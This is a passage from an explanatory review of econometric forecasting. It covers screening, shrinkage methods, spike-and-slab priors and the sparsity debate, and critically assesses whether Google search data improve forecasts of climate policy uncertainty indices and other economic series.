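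Growth in the S&P 500 passed only the wavelet coherence test, but it was kept as an exception because earlier research had established its importance. The S&P 500's dividend yield and the consumer price index also passed only that test, and both appear in the final model. The selection process left 60 series.

Requiring two passes seems strict. If the tests are independent and each wrongly passes a useless series 5% of the time, the chance of two or more false passes is:

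1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 1.4%

About 2 of 137 useless series would survive. But wavelet coherence passed 131 of the 137 series, so it barely screened anything. When one test passes everything, a series needs only one more pass from the other three, and the chance of getting it by luck is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

About 20 of 137 useless series would then survive. The 60 probably include fewer useless series than that, because some of the 137 presumably have a real link to climate policy uncertainty and Besher and colleagues removed near-duplicates. Even so, about half of the series that passed the rule would have failed it without wavelet coherence. One of these was the mortgage-to-income ratio, which later ranked first in the forecasting model.

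Wavelet coherence probably passed so many series because it makes thousands of comparisons. Over more than 30 years, almost any two economic series will move together at some cycle length for some period. A stricter test could require coherence over a minimum share of dates and cycle lengths.

The four tests are not really independent either, because they all use the same data. A chance resemblance that produces a high cross-correlation can also produce high transfer entropy. At the extreme, if all four always agreed, 5% of useless series would pass, or about 7 of 137.

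All 30 search terms passed the transfer entropy and cross-correlation tests, whereas fewer than a third of the macro-financial series passed transfer entropy. But Besher and colleagues list only the terms they kept, and the number expected to pass by chance depends on how many they tried. A shared trend may also have helped the terms pass, since the CPU index rises over time and interest in terms such as "greenwashing" or "energy transition" may rise too. The Granger test used month-to-month changes, which removes such trends, and 13 of the 30 terms failed it.

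### Ridge, LASSO and elastic net

Screening either keeps a covariate or drops it, while shrinkage allows a compromise by pulling estimated coefficients toward zero. Suppose a covariate's true coefficient is 0.1 and the standard error of its least-squares estimate is also 0.1. The expected squared error of the estimate is 0.1², or 0.01. Dropping the covariate gives the same error, because it sets the coefficient to zero instead of 0.1. Halving the estimate biases it downward by 0.05 but also halves its standard error, so the expected squared error is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, half that of either alternative.

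Ridge, LASSO and elastic net all shrink coefficients by adding a penalty to the least-squares objective. They minimise:

(1/2T) × Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ × [ ((1 − a)/2) × Σ β² + a × Σ |β| ]

The first part measures how far the fitted values, ŷ, lie from the data. The second penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge uses only the squares of the coefficients (a = 0), LASSO uses only their absolute values (a = 1), and elastic net uses a mixture. The forecaster standardises the covariates first, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether a series is in dollars or millions of dollars.

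When the covariates are standardised and uncorrelated, each method has a simple effect on a least-squares coefficient b. Ridge divides it by 1 + λ. LASSO moves it toward zero by λ, without crossing zero. Elastic net does the same with aλ in place of λ, then divides the result by 1 + (1 − a)λ. The table uses λ = 0.5, with a = 0.5 for elastic net.

| Least squares | Ridge | LASSO | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
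| 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.20 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge regression keeps every predictor, so it suits a target with many weak ones. LASSO selects a shorter list, which is easier to interpret but leaves out predictors with small real effects.

The methods also treat correlated covariates differently. Suppose two search terms are identical and their coefficients should sum to 1. Ridge gives each a coefficient of 0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². The LASSO penalty is the same for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, so when two terms are nearly identical, tiny differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. Elastic net was designed partly for this situation, and its squared penalty pushes similar covariates toward similar coefficients.

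The forecaster must choose the penalty strength, λ, from the data. Cross-validation does this by dividing the training data into blocks, predicting each block from the others and picking the λ with the smallest error. When monthly data are persistent, values in a block are similar to those just before and after it, so it is safer to predict only later months from earlier ones.

Ferrara and Simoni use generalised cross-validation, a formula that estimates forecast error without dividing the data:

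GCV = (mean squared training error) / (1 − d/T)²

Here d is the effective number of coefficients. For ridge regression with k standardised, uncorrelated covariates, d is k/(1 + λ), so 100 covariates with λ = 4 give d = 20. If T is 80, a model with a training error of 4.0 and d = 20 scores 7.1. A less heavily penalised model with a training error of 3.0 and d = 40 scores 12, so the forecaster chooses the first penalty, which has the lower score. Ferrara and Simoni prove that in large samples this choice forecasts as well as the best possible penalty, again assuming independent observations.

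Shrinkage reduces the harm from extra candidates but does not eliminate it. In one of their simulations, Ferrara and Simoni raised the number of candidates from 150 to 200 and the number of relevant ones from 105 to 110, while keeping 100 observations. The training error fell in most cases, and the forecast error rose.

*Google search trends and stock markets* (Szczygielski, Charteris and colleagues, 2023) shows how unstable the selected terms can be. The study started with 46 search terms that Google associates with "stock market" or "stock markets". It used daily data from June 2016 to May 2021 and summarised the returns of 76 national markets in six statistical factors. For each factor, it ran elastic net repeatedly, raising the penalty until only one term was left. This term was different for each factor: "dow jones", "stock market futures", "live stock market", "futures market", "asian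 stock markets" and "today stock market".

Szczygielski and colleagues originally dropped weekend searches. When they instead averaged Saturday, Sunday and Monday, only "futures market" and "today stock market" remained from the original list, and the second now entered with a three-day delay. The search index built from the new terms was noisier but still moved closely with the original. Different terms can evidently carry much the same information, so a forecast may be fairly stable even when the selected terms change.

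The benefit of selection was modest. The index built from the six terms explained 9.9% of the variation in a weighted average of the six factors. A plain average of all the terms related to "stock markets", with no selection, explained 8.1%. Both figures measure the fit to the same data that Szczygielski and colleagues used to choose the terms, so the comparison favours the selected index.

### The spike-and-slab prior

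The spike-and-slab prior in a BSTS model gives each covariate a probability π of having a non-zero coefficient. The "spike" is the remaining probability, 1 − π, that the coefficient is exactly zero. The "slab" is a wide bell curve centred on zero that describes the likely values of a non-zero coefficient.

Forecasters usually set π through the expected model size, the number of covariates they expect to matter:

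π = (expected model size) / (number of candidates)

With 90 candidates and an expected model size of 5, the prior inclusion probability π is 1/18, or 5.6%, for each candidate. The model can include more or fewer than five covariates, but each one needs evidence to enter.

The data then update the prior inclusion probability π to a posterior inclusion probability. If a covariate has prior odds of 1 to 17, and the observed data are 17 times as likely with it in the model as without it, its posterior odds are 1 to 1 and its posterior inclusion probability is 50%. This probability depends heavily on the expected model size.

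| Expected size, of 90 | Prior inclusion | Inclusion after the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 16% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 50% |
| 30 | 33.3% | 89% |

A predictor's inclusion probability is hard to interpret without knowing the prior. A forecaster can check how much the result depends on the prior by repeating the analysis with several expected model sizes.

With 90 candidates there are more than 10²⁷ possible combinations, too many to evaluate one by one. The software instead samples combinations by randomly adding and removing covariates, and it draws those with more support from the data and the prior more often. A covariate's inclusion probability is the share of draws that contain it. The forecast averages over the draws, so it does not depend on a single combination.

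In the version Besher and colleagues used, the slab shrinks the coefficients of included covariates only slightly, because the prior guess of zero has the weight of one observation and the data cover 411 months. Their model therefore limits overfitting mainly by leaving covariates out, whereas ridge regression keeps them all and shrinks their coefficients.

### Common factors and averaged forecasts

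Forecasters can also combine the candidates into a few weighted averages, called common factors, instead of choosing among them. Employment, production and retail sales tend to rise and fall together, so a few factors can summarise dozens of series. For example, the six factors of Szczygielski and colleagues captured 48% of the variance of returns across 76 markets. Under the least-squares formula above, replacing 137 series with five factors would reduce the error added by estimating coefficients from 50% to about 1%, ignoring the error in estimating the factors.

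The drawback is that the usual method builds the factors without using the target variable. The largest factor in US data probably tracks the business cycle, which may have little to do with a dispute over climate rules. *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019) compared the approaches in forecasts of GDP components based on more than 2,000 series. For investment, most methods that select a few predictors had similar accuracy. The factor models were less accurate, mostly because of their errors from 2008 to 2014. Simple models without covariates were usually the least accurate, but they were slightly more accurate than the others when forecasting two quarters ahead during the calm years from 2005 to 2007.

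Another option is to fit many small models, each with one or two covariates, and average their forecasts. If n forecasts are unbiased, with equal error variance v and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the average forecast's error is:

v × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] / n

Averaging two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts the error variance by 25%, while averaging 90 forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by only about 10%. One-covariate models of an uncertainty index are likely to resemble the second case because they all miss the same surprise events.

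### A few predictors or many

The best method depends partly on whether a few predictors matter or many do. Economists call a model sparse if only a few coefficients are non-zero and dense if many are. *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2012) defines a sparse model as one with far fewer non-zero coefficients than observations, where researchers don't know in advance which coefficients are non-zero. It also allows for approximate sparsity, in which a few predictors give a good approximation and the rest contribute very little.

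Suppose 90 uncorrelated covariates together explain 30% of a target's variance and the forecaster has 411 months of data. If the signal is sparse, with three covariates explaining 10% each, their t-statistics in one-at-a-time regressions would average about 6.8, and screening would find them easily. If the signal is dense, with each of the 90 explaining a third of 1%, the t-statistics would average about 1.2, and only about one in five covariates would pass the usual threshold of 1.96. Screening would then discard most of the useful information, while ridge would keep it. Even plain least squares with all 90 would be slightly better than using no covariates, because 30% exceeds the break-even point of 22%.

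LASSO and similar methods cannot show whether few or many predictors matter, because they tend to select a short list either way. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) cites a warning from statisticians that the absolute-value penalty works well only if the truth is sparse, with few predictors that matter. It still describes data-driven selection as an improvement on the older habit of picking a few variables by hand, which also assumes sparsity.

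*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) uses a spike-and-slab prior and estimates both the inclusion probability and the amount of shrinkage instead of fixing them in advance. The model can therefore explain the data with a few large coefficients, many small ones or anything in between. The paper applies it to six datasets, two each from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance.

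The results rarely favoured one short list of predictors. The posterior probability was usually spread over a wide range of models, many with a large number of predictors. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) reports that the result was not sparse in five of the six applications. In an earlier version of their paper, Giannone and colleagues add that a clear pattern of sparsity appears only if the researcher strongly favours very small models from the start, which is why the paper is subtitled *The Illusion of Sparsity*.

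The finding combines two easily confused claims, that many predictors matter and that the data cannot show which ones matter, even if only a few do. When predictors are correlated, several different short lists can fit about equally well, and the probability spreads over all of them. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, stresses the second claim, that economic data are usually not informative enough to justify selecting a handful of predictors. This is the safer reading, and it is enough to cast doubt on any claim to have identified the drivers of a series from one selected list.

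*The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* examines how much the result depends on the prior. Giannone and colleagues draw all the non-zero coefficients from the same bell curve. If a few coefficients are large and many are tiny, that curve fits neither group well, and the estimated number of predictors may depend on its shape. Repeating the analysis with other shapes is a reasonable check.

None of the six datasets had a policy uncertainty index as its target, so the debate does not show which method will forecast such an index best. Screening helped Ferrara and Simoni's nowcasts unevenly, which suggests that the best method may even change with the business cycle. A forecaster has reason to try at least one sparse method, such as LASSO, and one dense method, such as ridge, and to be suspicious if a predictor looks important in only one of them.

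### Correlated predictors and inclusion probabilities

Correlation between covariates also makes individual inclusion probabilities misleading. Suppose A and B are two nearly identical measures of housing construction, each with a prior inclusion probability of 10%. The data are 40 times as likely with just one of them in the model as with neither. With both, the data are only 20 times as likely as with neither, because the second measure adds a coefficient without improving the fit.

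| Model | Prior probability | Relative support from the data | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 9.9% |
| A only | 0.09 | 40 | 3.60 | 43.8% |
| B only | 0.09 | 40 | 3.60 | 43.8% |
| Both | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 | 2.4% |

A and B each have an inclusion probability of about 46%, the sum of the two rows that contain that covariate. A forecaster who keeps only covariates above 50% would drop both, although the probability that at least one belongs in the model is 90%. If B had never been a candidate, A's inclusion probability would have been 82%. With ten near-copies, each might have only about 10%.

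Besher and colleagues cite this dilution as a reason for removing near-duplicates before fitting the model. That helps, but the final ranking then partly reflects the screening. A series can rank above another because its near-duplicates were removed and the other's were not.

In Besher and colleagues' 24-month model for climate policy uncertainty, the mortgage-to-income ratio had the highest inclusion probability among the macro-financial covariates. Industrial production, business confidence, housing permits in the Northeast and housing starts were also in the top ten. Unemployment, house price growth and credit growth had low probabilities, and the ratio of households' interest payments to income did not appear at all. Besher and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the higher-ranked series. If so, a series with a low inclusion probability may still be related to climate policy uncertainty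 but adds little information beyond the other series.

Besher and colleagues also argue that the selected variables make economic sense, and take this as evidence that the model's accuracy is no coincidence. The argument is weak because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any result. In their separate estimates of how the CPU index responds to economic changes, higher residential investment relative to GDP tends to raise uncertainty, while more housing permits tend to lower it. They attribute the increase to the prospect of stricter environmental rules and the decrease to a stronger economy. Both explanations are reasonable, but the two series measure much the same activity, so economic reasoning alone would not have ruled out the opposite result for either one.

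## Tests on uncertainty indices

Plausible drivers do not always improve a forecast, so testing whether search data help requires comparing errors with and without them on months the model has not seen. Besher and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind on a policy uncertainty index. The first version of their paper, from 2025, compares forecasts that use all covariates with forecasts that use none. The 2026 version compares forecasts that use only macro-financial covariates with forecasts that also use searches. Together, the two versions separate the effect of the searches from that of the economic data, at least for the main US climate policy uncertainty (CPU) index.

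### One test window per horizon

The test covers the main US index, the alternative US index and the global index. Eight models each forecast the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months of the data, which end in June 2023.

| Horizon | Last training month | Test window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | March 2023 | April to June 2023 |
| 6 months | December 2022 | January to June 2023 |
| 12 months | June 2022 | July 2022 to June 2023 |
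| 24 months | June 2021 | July 2021 to June 2023 |

Every forecast starts from a single date, and its score averages the errors over the whole window. The 24-month result therefore combines errors from forecasts made 1 to 24 months ahead, whereas Degiannakis and Filis scored their European forecasts separately at each horizon, from several dozen starting dates. The four test windows also overlap. All of them include April to June 2023, and together they cover only 24 different months.

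The first version also had a 1-month test, for June 2023, when the index was about 218. BSTS missed that value by 6.1 points without covariates and by 2.1 points with them, a 66% reduction in error that is based on only one month.

Besides BSTS, the models are ARIMA, ARFIMA, a small neural network called ARNN that predicts from past values, and four newer methods. N-BEATS is a deep network of blocks, each modeling what the earlier blocks left unexplained. N-HiTS is similar but works at several time scales. DLinear splits the series into a trend and a remainder and fits a linear equation to each. NLinear subtracts the latest value from the series, applies a linear equation and adds the value back.

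The covariates are 30 search terms and the 60 macro-financial series that passed the two-of-four screening rule. The search terms range from "climate policy" and "carbon tax" to "electric vehicle" and "sustainable living", and many measure interest in the environment more than uncertainty about policy. All 30 search series are worldwide, although two of the three targets are US indices. US searches would be a more natural place to look for early signs of a dispute in Congress.

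### Results for the main US index

The table shows the errors of BSTS, the model that Besher and colleagues recommend. The figures without covariates come from the first version of the paper, and those with macro-financial series alone come from the second. The RMSE with searches added is the same in both versions.

| Months | RMSE, no covariates | RMSE, macro-financial | RMSE, macro-financial and searches | MAPE, no covariates | MAPE, macro-financial and searches |
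|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.93 | 10.38 | 10.66 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 24.30 | 24.37 | 24.20 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 12 | 41.90 | 41.90 | 44.15 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| 24 | 71.45 | 72.95 | 66.44 | 20.6% | 18.2% |

Adding search data to the macro-financial series raised RMSE by 2.7% at 3 months and 5.4% at 12 months, but lowered it by 0.7% at 6 months and 8.9% at 24 months. Only the 24-month gain is large enough to interest a forecaster.

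At 12 months, the full set of covariates lowered MAPE from 13.1% to 11.3% and the average miss from 31.9 to 29.4 points compared with no covariates, but it raised RMSE. The forecast was closer in a typical month but further off in the worst ones. The full set is therefore the better choice for estimating ordinary months, but not for a user who mainly fears an unexpected spike.

The macro-financial series barely improved the forecasts on their own. They reduced RMSE by 5% at 3 months, made almost no difference at 6 and 12, and raised it by 2% at 24. The 24-month result matters for the paper's economic argument because Besher and colleagues rank the mortgage-to-income ratio first using their model for that horizon. The ratio may well be related to climate policy uncertainty, but the macro-financial series as a group did not improve the 24-month forecast. They might still help in combination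 with the searches, though the comparison lacks the searches-only model needed to test this.

Adding the full set of covariates must have improved the forecast in several of the 24 months. It cut the total squared error from about 122,500 to 105,900. A drop in one month's absolute error from 200 points to 153 could produce that cut, but it would lower the average absolute error by only 2 points. The average fell by 6.5 points, from 51.2 to 44.7.

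Those months are not independent evidence, however, because all 24 forecasts lie on one path, drawn in June 2021. The path was mostly too low, as shown by a SMAPE of 22.3% at 24 months against a MAPE of 20.6%. SMAPE, the symmetric version of MAPE, divides each miss by the average of the actual value and the forecast, so it exceeds MAPE when forecasts fall short. Because the index was above the path for most of the two years, anything that raised the path would have improved the forecasts for many months at once. Rising public interest in climate terms could have raised it without helping to predict any particular dispute.

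The four test windows also differ in difficulty. Besher and colleagues report a scaled error, which is the average miss divided by the average month-to-month change. Dividing the average miss by the scaled error therefore gives that average change, which is 5.8 points for the 3-month test, 29.4 for the 6-month test, 34.9 for the 12-month test and 61.4 for the 24-month test. By the paper's formula, the average change should be calculated from the training months, but these are nearly the same in all four tests and could not produce such different values. The figures more likely describe the test months. If so, the 3-month test fell in an exceptionally calm quarter and the 24-month test in a turbulent period, and part of the rise in RMSE from 11 to 71 is unrelated to the length of the forecast.

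### The alternative US and global indices

Two more indices give eight more comparisons. The table shows how much the RMSE of BSTS changed when search data were added to the macro-financial series, with improvements shown as negative numbers.

| Months | Main US index | Alternative US index | Global index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.7% | +1.6% | −12.2% |
| 6 | −0.7% | −26.6% | −5.7% |
| 12 | +5.4% | +18.3% | +0.4% |
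| 24 | −8.9% | −7.9% | −0.5% |

Search data lowered RMSE in 7 of the 12 cases, about what chance would give, and MAPE in 9. If the cases were independent, search data with no predictive value would lower MAPE in at least 9 cases about 7% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the windows overlap and two of the indices measure US climate policy. Neither count supports the claim by Besher and colleagues that search data improve the forecasts "consistently".

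On all three indices, adding search data lowered RMSE at 6 months, raised it at 12 and lowered it again at 24. It's also hard to see why a real signal would vanish at one year and return at two, though it might fade at longer horizons or arrive after a fixed delay. The results are unstable even when the test periods overlap. On the alternative US index, RMSE fell by 27% in the 6-month test and rose by 18% in the 12-month test, although the 6-month window is the second half of the 12-month one.

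The most believable gains are for the global index at 3 and 6 months. The searches are worldwide, so they suit a global target better than a US one, and as an early sign of public concern they should help most at short horizons. The gains also hold against the simpler ARIMA and ARFIMA models. These apparently ran without covariates, since the results for the global index list them under their plain names and give identical errors for both sets of covariates. At 3 months, the better of the two had an RMSE of 35.2, compared with 34.7 for BSTS with macro-financial series and 30.5 for BSTS with searches added. At 6 months, the figures were 34.5, 34.6 and 32.6. Nearly all the improvement at these horizons therefore came when searches were added.

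At 24 months, by contrast, BSTS achieved almost all of its gain over the better plain model without searches. The plain model had an RMSE of 53.3, compared with 44.9 for BSTS with macro-financial series and 44.7 for BSTS with searches. The gain may not come from covariates at all, since BSTS also has a different trend, and there is no result for the global index from BSTS without covariates.

Even the 3-month gain was small compared with the improvement from using a different model. ARNN with macro-financial series had an RMSE of 18.5 on the global index, about 40% below the best BSTS result. Adding searches raised ARNN's RMSE to 34.1 and NLinear's from 19.9 to 68.1. Across the alternative US and global indices, searches lowered RMSE in only 18 of the 48 comparisons for models other than BSTS.

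### Models that did worse with covariates

In the first version, most of the models forecast the main US index better without covariates, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The table shows how much each model's RMSE changed when Besher and colleagues added the 60 macro-financial series and the search terms.

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
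| ARFIMA | +1% | 0% | −2% | 0% |
| ARIMA | +69% | +30% | +52% | +16% |
| ARNN | −38% | −29% | −9% | −4% |
| BSTS | −3% | 0% | +5% | −7% |
| N-BEATS | +78% | +98% | +193% | +49% |
| N-HiTS | −29% | +45% | +93% | +70% |
| DLinear | +146% | +53% | +36% | +38% |
| NLinear | +102% | +45% | +41% | +42% |

The covariates raised the error in 22 of the 32 cases, often by a lot. Besher and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The other models had to use every covariate, while the spike-and-slab prior let BSTS set most coefficients to zero. That explanation fits what theory predicts for about 90 covariates and some 400 months of data. It also gives BSTS an advantage, because a forecaster can include many doubtful covariates without making the forecast much worse, whereas the covariates in this test nearly tripled the 12-month error of N-BEATS.

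A model protected from bad covariates may still gain little from good ones, though. In three of the four tests, BSTS gained less than 3% or lost accuracy. The covariates also helped ARNN at every horizon even though it has no selection step, which complicates the explanation. ARNN's gains shrink steadily from 38% to 4% as the horizon grows, as expected if the signal is short-lived. Those gains were also easier to achieve, because ARNN was much less accurate than BSTS without the covariates. At 3 months, adding them reduced its RMSE from 34.0 to 21.1, still about twice that of BSTS.

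Forecasters want the most accurate model available, so it makes sense to compare the best model without covariates to the best model with them. By RMSE, ARFIMA was best in both groups at 3 months, scoring 7.33 without covariates and 7.38 with them. BSTS was best in both groups at 6 months (24.30 without, 24.20 with) and 12 months (41.90 without, 44.15 with). At 24 months, N-HiTS without covariates scored 68.29 and BSTS with covariates scored 66.44, an improvement of 2.7%. By MAPE, the best model with covariates was more accurate at all four horizons, by 4% at 3 months and 12% at 24 months.

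Besher and colleagues nevertheless call forecasts without covariates "economically meaningless", because such forecasts ignore the forces that drive the index. This objection is reasonable if the purpose is explanation, since a finance ministry can't use a trend line to work out how a housing slump might affect climate policy. But readers need the forecasts without covariates to judge whether the covariates improve accuracy, and the 2026 version drops this comparison for the main index.

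The ARIMA model included every covariate at once, without shrinkage, so the comparison also does not prove that covariates are useless in the other models. A fairer test would compare BSTS with an ARIMA model that uses three or four well-chosen covariates, or with a LASSO regression on the same covariates.

### Ranks, thresholds and changing coefficients

Besher and colleagues rank the models by RMSE in each test and average the ranks. In the 2026 version, BSTS with searches has an average rank of 2.50, and BSTS with macro-financial series alone has 3.08, a difference of 0.58 places. By the usual formula, sixteen combinations of model and covariates ranked on 12 independent tests would need average ranks almost 7 places apart to differ at the 5% level. The ranking can therefore distinguish BSTS from the weakest neural networks, but not BSTS with searches from BSTS without them.

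The first version reports average ranks of 2.20 for BSTS with covariates and 2.80 for BSTS without. These ranks are averaged over five horizons, so the single month of June 2023 counts as much as the two-year test. Besher and colleagues call the difference marginal, and prefer the model with covariates partly because its forecasts are easier to interpret.

The tests also use Murphy diagrams, which show at what levels of the index a forecast goes wrong. For a threshold θ, a month's score is the distance from θ to the actual value if θ lies between the forecast and the actual value, and zero otherwise. If the forecast is 180 and the actual value is 240, a threshold of 200 gives a score of 40, a threshold of 230 gives 10, and a threshold of 250 gives 0. The score at a given threshold matters to someone who will act if uncertainty passes that level. The diagram plots the average score at each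 threshold, and the area under the curve is half the mean squared error, so the diagram breaks that error down by the level of the index.

In the 24-month test on the main US index, BSTS with covariates had lower scores than BSTS without covariates and ARIMA at most thresholds. Its advantage was clearest at low and middle thresholds and shrank above about 225. Besher and colleagues attribute this to a heavier penalty on forecasts that are too high. But their formula penalises any forecast on the wrong side of a threshold, and the forecasts in this test were mostly too low. A simpler reading is that the covariates helped predict the general level of uncertainty but not so much the spikes. A level of 225 is far above the training average of 95, but the index was near 225 even in the calm spring of 2023, so a policymaker who wants warning of unusual turmoil would look at thresholds above that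 level.

Another test allowed the regression coefficients to drift over time, but fixed coefficients gave more accurate forecasts for all three indices. The relationships may be fairly stable, or there may be too little data to track dozens of drifting coefficients. In the second case, fixed coefficients would forecast better even if the true relationships had changed. Scott and Varian recommended drifting coefficients for only a few covariates for much the same reason. The test would be more informative if it allowed only one or two coefficients to drift.

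The paper's title refers to probabilistic forecasts, and BSTS gives a range for each month as well as a single figure. Besher and colleagues plot 95% credible intervals, ranges that the model gives a 95% probability of containing the actual value, for the 6-month test on each index. They find that BSTS follows the swings of the test period better than ARIMA, whose forecast is too smooth. The plots cover 18 months in total, which is too few to check the intervals, since ranges with a true coverage of 90% would still contain all 18 values about 15% of the time, even if the months were independent. The paper's five error measures apply only to the single-figure forecasts.

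### Gaps in the design

Google's search data begin in January 2004, so they don't cover the first 201 months of the main US index. Besher and colleagues do not explain how they filled the gap, and their choice could affect the result. If they entered zeros, a search term could look important only because its values start in 2004. For example, if the CPU index averaged 70 before 2004 and 110 afterwards, and a search term averaged 0 and then 40, a coefficient of 1 would account for the whole rise in the index's average, even if the monthly movements of the two series were unrelated. BSTS includes a trend that could absorb the same rise, so the distortion might be small, but readers cannot tell from the published errors.

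They may instead have dropped the early months. The 24-month model with searches would then have 210 months of training data, while the model with macro-financial series alone could have 411. Any difference between them would reflect both the searches and the loss of older data, and dropping older data might itself help with an index that has trended upward. The gap is only 48 months for the global index, which is another reason to give its results somewhat more weight.

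The choice of trend raises a similar doubt. The paper's "optimal" BSTS model has a different structure at each horizon. At 3 months it combines a level, an autoregressive part and a seasonal pattern, and at 6 months a trend with a slope replaces the level. The seasonal pattern disappears at 12 months and returns at 24, which is strange, because whether an index is seasonal should not depend on the forecast horizon. The paper does not state whether the researchers chose these structures using training data, which would be harmless, or by picking the lowest error in the test window. If they used the test window, the reported errors are too low, and the advantage of BSTS over models without such tuning is partly artificial.

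The paper leaves unclear whether the tests used covariate values from after the forecast date, which is the most important question about them. The 24-month gain is a reason to suspect they did, because a short-lived search signal should have almost disappeared by then.

The gain from adding searches very probably extends beyond the first three months of the window, where a real signal might help. Adding searches lowered the RMSE on the main index by 8.9%, and therefore the squared error by 17%. Perfect forecasts for the first three months alone could achieve that only if those months held at least 17% of the total squared error. They make up 12.5% of the window and are normally the easiest to forecast. The improvement could reflect a slow rise in public interest that was already visible in 2021, or searches made after the forecast date.

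The code and data are public, so a reader can check whether the 24-month BSTS forecast used the searches observed from July 2021 to June 2023. The reader would need to check the deep networks separately, because the Python library that Besher and colleagues used for them can work from past covariate values alone. BSTS may therefore have used information that the networks did not.

Some of the published numbers are also wrong or doubtful. On the alternative US index, the errors of ARFIMA with macro-financial series match those of ARIMA with searches at 6 months and those of ARNN with searches at 12 months, to three decimals on all five measures. Different models with different covariates would not match this closely by chance, so these are probably copying mistakes. In the first version, the average miss of BSTS with covariates at 6 months appears as 5.572, but the scaled error beside it implies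 15.57, so a digit is missing.

None of these slips changes a BSTS figure in the comparisons above. But it looks odd that the 12-month BSTS RMSE on the main index is 41.90 both without covariates and with the macro-financial series. The prior may have excluded nearly all the series, but even then two separate runs would usually differ a little because BSTS relies on random draws.

Besher and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses heavily on the United States and leaves out political and environmental events such as elections, changes of government and extreme weather. Elections would be a useful addition because their dates are known in advance.

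A stronger test is now possible because the data used by Besher and colleagues end in June 2023. Gavriilidis and colleagues, one of whom created the main US index in that study, publish updated data, and their newer US index shows a recent upward trend. With data up to November 2026, a forecaster could keep the model as it stood in June 2023 and make a new forecast every month. That would give 39 forecasts at 3 months and 18 at 24 months, compared with one of each in the original study. The 24-month forecasts would overlap heavily, but the 3-month ones would provide a reasonable test of whether search data improve short-range forecasts.

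### Uncertainty among households and professionals

Surveys measure uncertainty from what people expect, rather than from what journalists write, as newspaper indices do. In a doctoral thesis, *Essays on economic forecasting with alternative datasets* (2024), Bantis forecast three survey-type measures of US inflation uncertainty, which capture how much households, investors and professional forecasters disagree about future prices.

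Suppose three households expect inflation of 1%, 4% and 7%, and three professional forecasters expect 2.3%, 2.5% and 2.7%. The standard deviation, a common measure of disagreement, is 3 percentage points for the households and 0.2 percentage points for the professionals. Disagreement is only a proxy for uncertainty. If every household expected exactly 4% but would not be surprised by anything from 0% to 8%, disagreement would be zero even though uncertainty was high.

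Bantis built the predictors from inflation-related keywords in two sources, Google Trends and Bloomberg's News Trends, which tracks news coverage. The results depended on whose uncertainty was the target:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Households | Google and news data gave significant improvements at short horizons |
| Investors | Macroeconomic predictors were more valuable |
| Professional forecasters | Neither Google nor news data predicted the measure effectively |

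This ordering makes sense because the people who search Google for "inflation" when prices worry them come from much the same population as the households that answer surveys. Professional forecasters already have models and official statistics, so they learn little from a surge in public searches. The gain is also limited to short horizons, which fits a signal that fades quickly and is easier to believe than a gain at two years.

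Most of the improvement for households emerged recently. Bantis concludes that search and news data are most useful in uncertain times, which may well be true, since people have little reason to look up inflation when prices are stable. But the improvement could also be specific to this recent period. Because the thesis was completed in 2024, the period probably includes the surge in prices after the pandemic, when searches, news coverage and disagreement about inflation would all have risen together. Only another bout of inflation would show whether the relationship returns.

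The result for households does not carry over directly to the EPU or CPU indices, because these are built from newspaper text, and Bontempi and colleagues found that searches and newspaper coverage of policy have little in common from month to month. The thesis does suggest that search data are more likely to help when the forecast target is closer to the worries of the general public.

In a master's thesis on Finland and Germany, Heikkinen did not find a link between Google searches and policy-related uncertainty similar to the one Donadelli had reported for the US. The thesis is mainly about estimating GDP and does not forecast an uncertainty index, so it provides little evidence about forecast accuracy at any horizon. Still, the correlation that such a forecast would depend on may differ between countries, and a forecaster would have to establish it again for each new index.

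## What search data add to forecasts of other economic series

Economists have tested search data far more often on unemployment, GDP and other official statistics than on uncertainty indices. The gains in accuracy range from large to none, and often depend on how accurate the forecast was without search data.

### The current month

Statistics offices publish their figures after the period has ended, and search data can fill the gap. Varian and Choi (2009), in the Google blog post *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, use car sales as an example. The official figure for March comes out in mid-April, while Google reports vehicle searches almost at once. If people look up cars shortly before buying one, searches in early March may help to estimate that month's sales. Choi and Varian (2012), in a journal article with the same title, also apply the idea to unemployment claims, travel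 and consumer confidence.

The early gains in accuracy varied widely. *Google's MIDAS Touch* (Smith, 2016) reports that searches improved some of Choi and Varian's first nowcasts by only a few percent, but those of housing starts by 12% and car sales by 18%. *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?* (Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average error for new US unemployment claims fell by 11% overall and by 21% during recessions. In a set of slides, Choi and Varian report that the average error for monthly housing sales fell by 25%, from 16% to 12%. That test covered only 2010, so it included at most 12 forecasts.

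The benchmark for unemployment claims was an AR(1) model, which is easy to beat. Results for US consumer confidence show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Scott and Varian reported an improvement of about 14% over an AR(1) model. Niesert and colleagues compared a BSTS model with the same model without search data and found a 4% improvement. The improvement fell below 1% when they estimated the model using only past data, as a real forecaster must.

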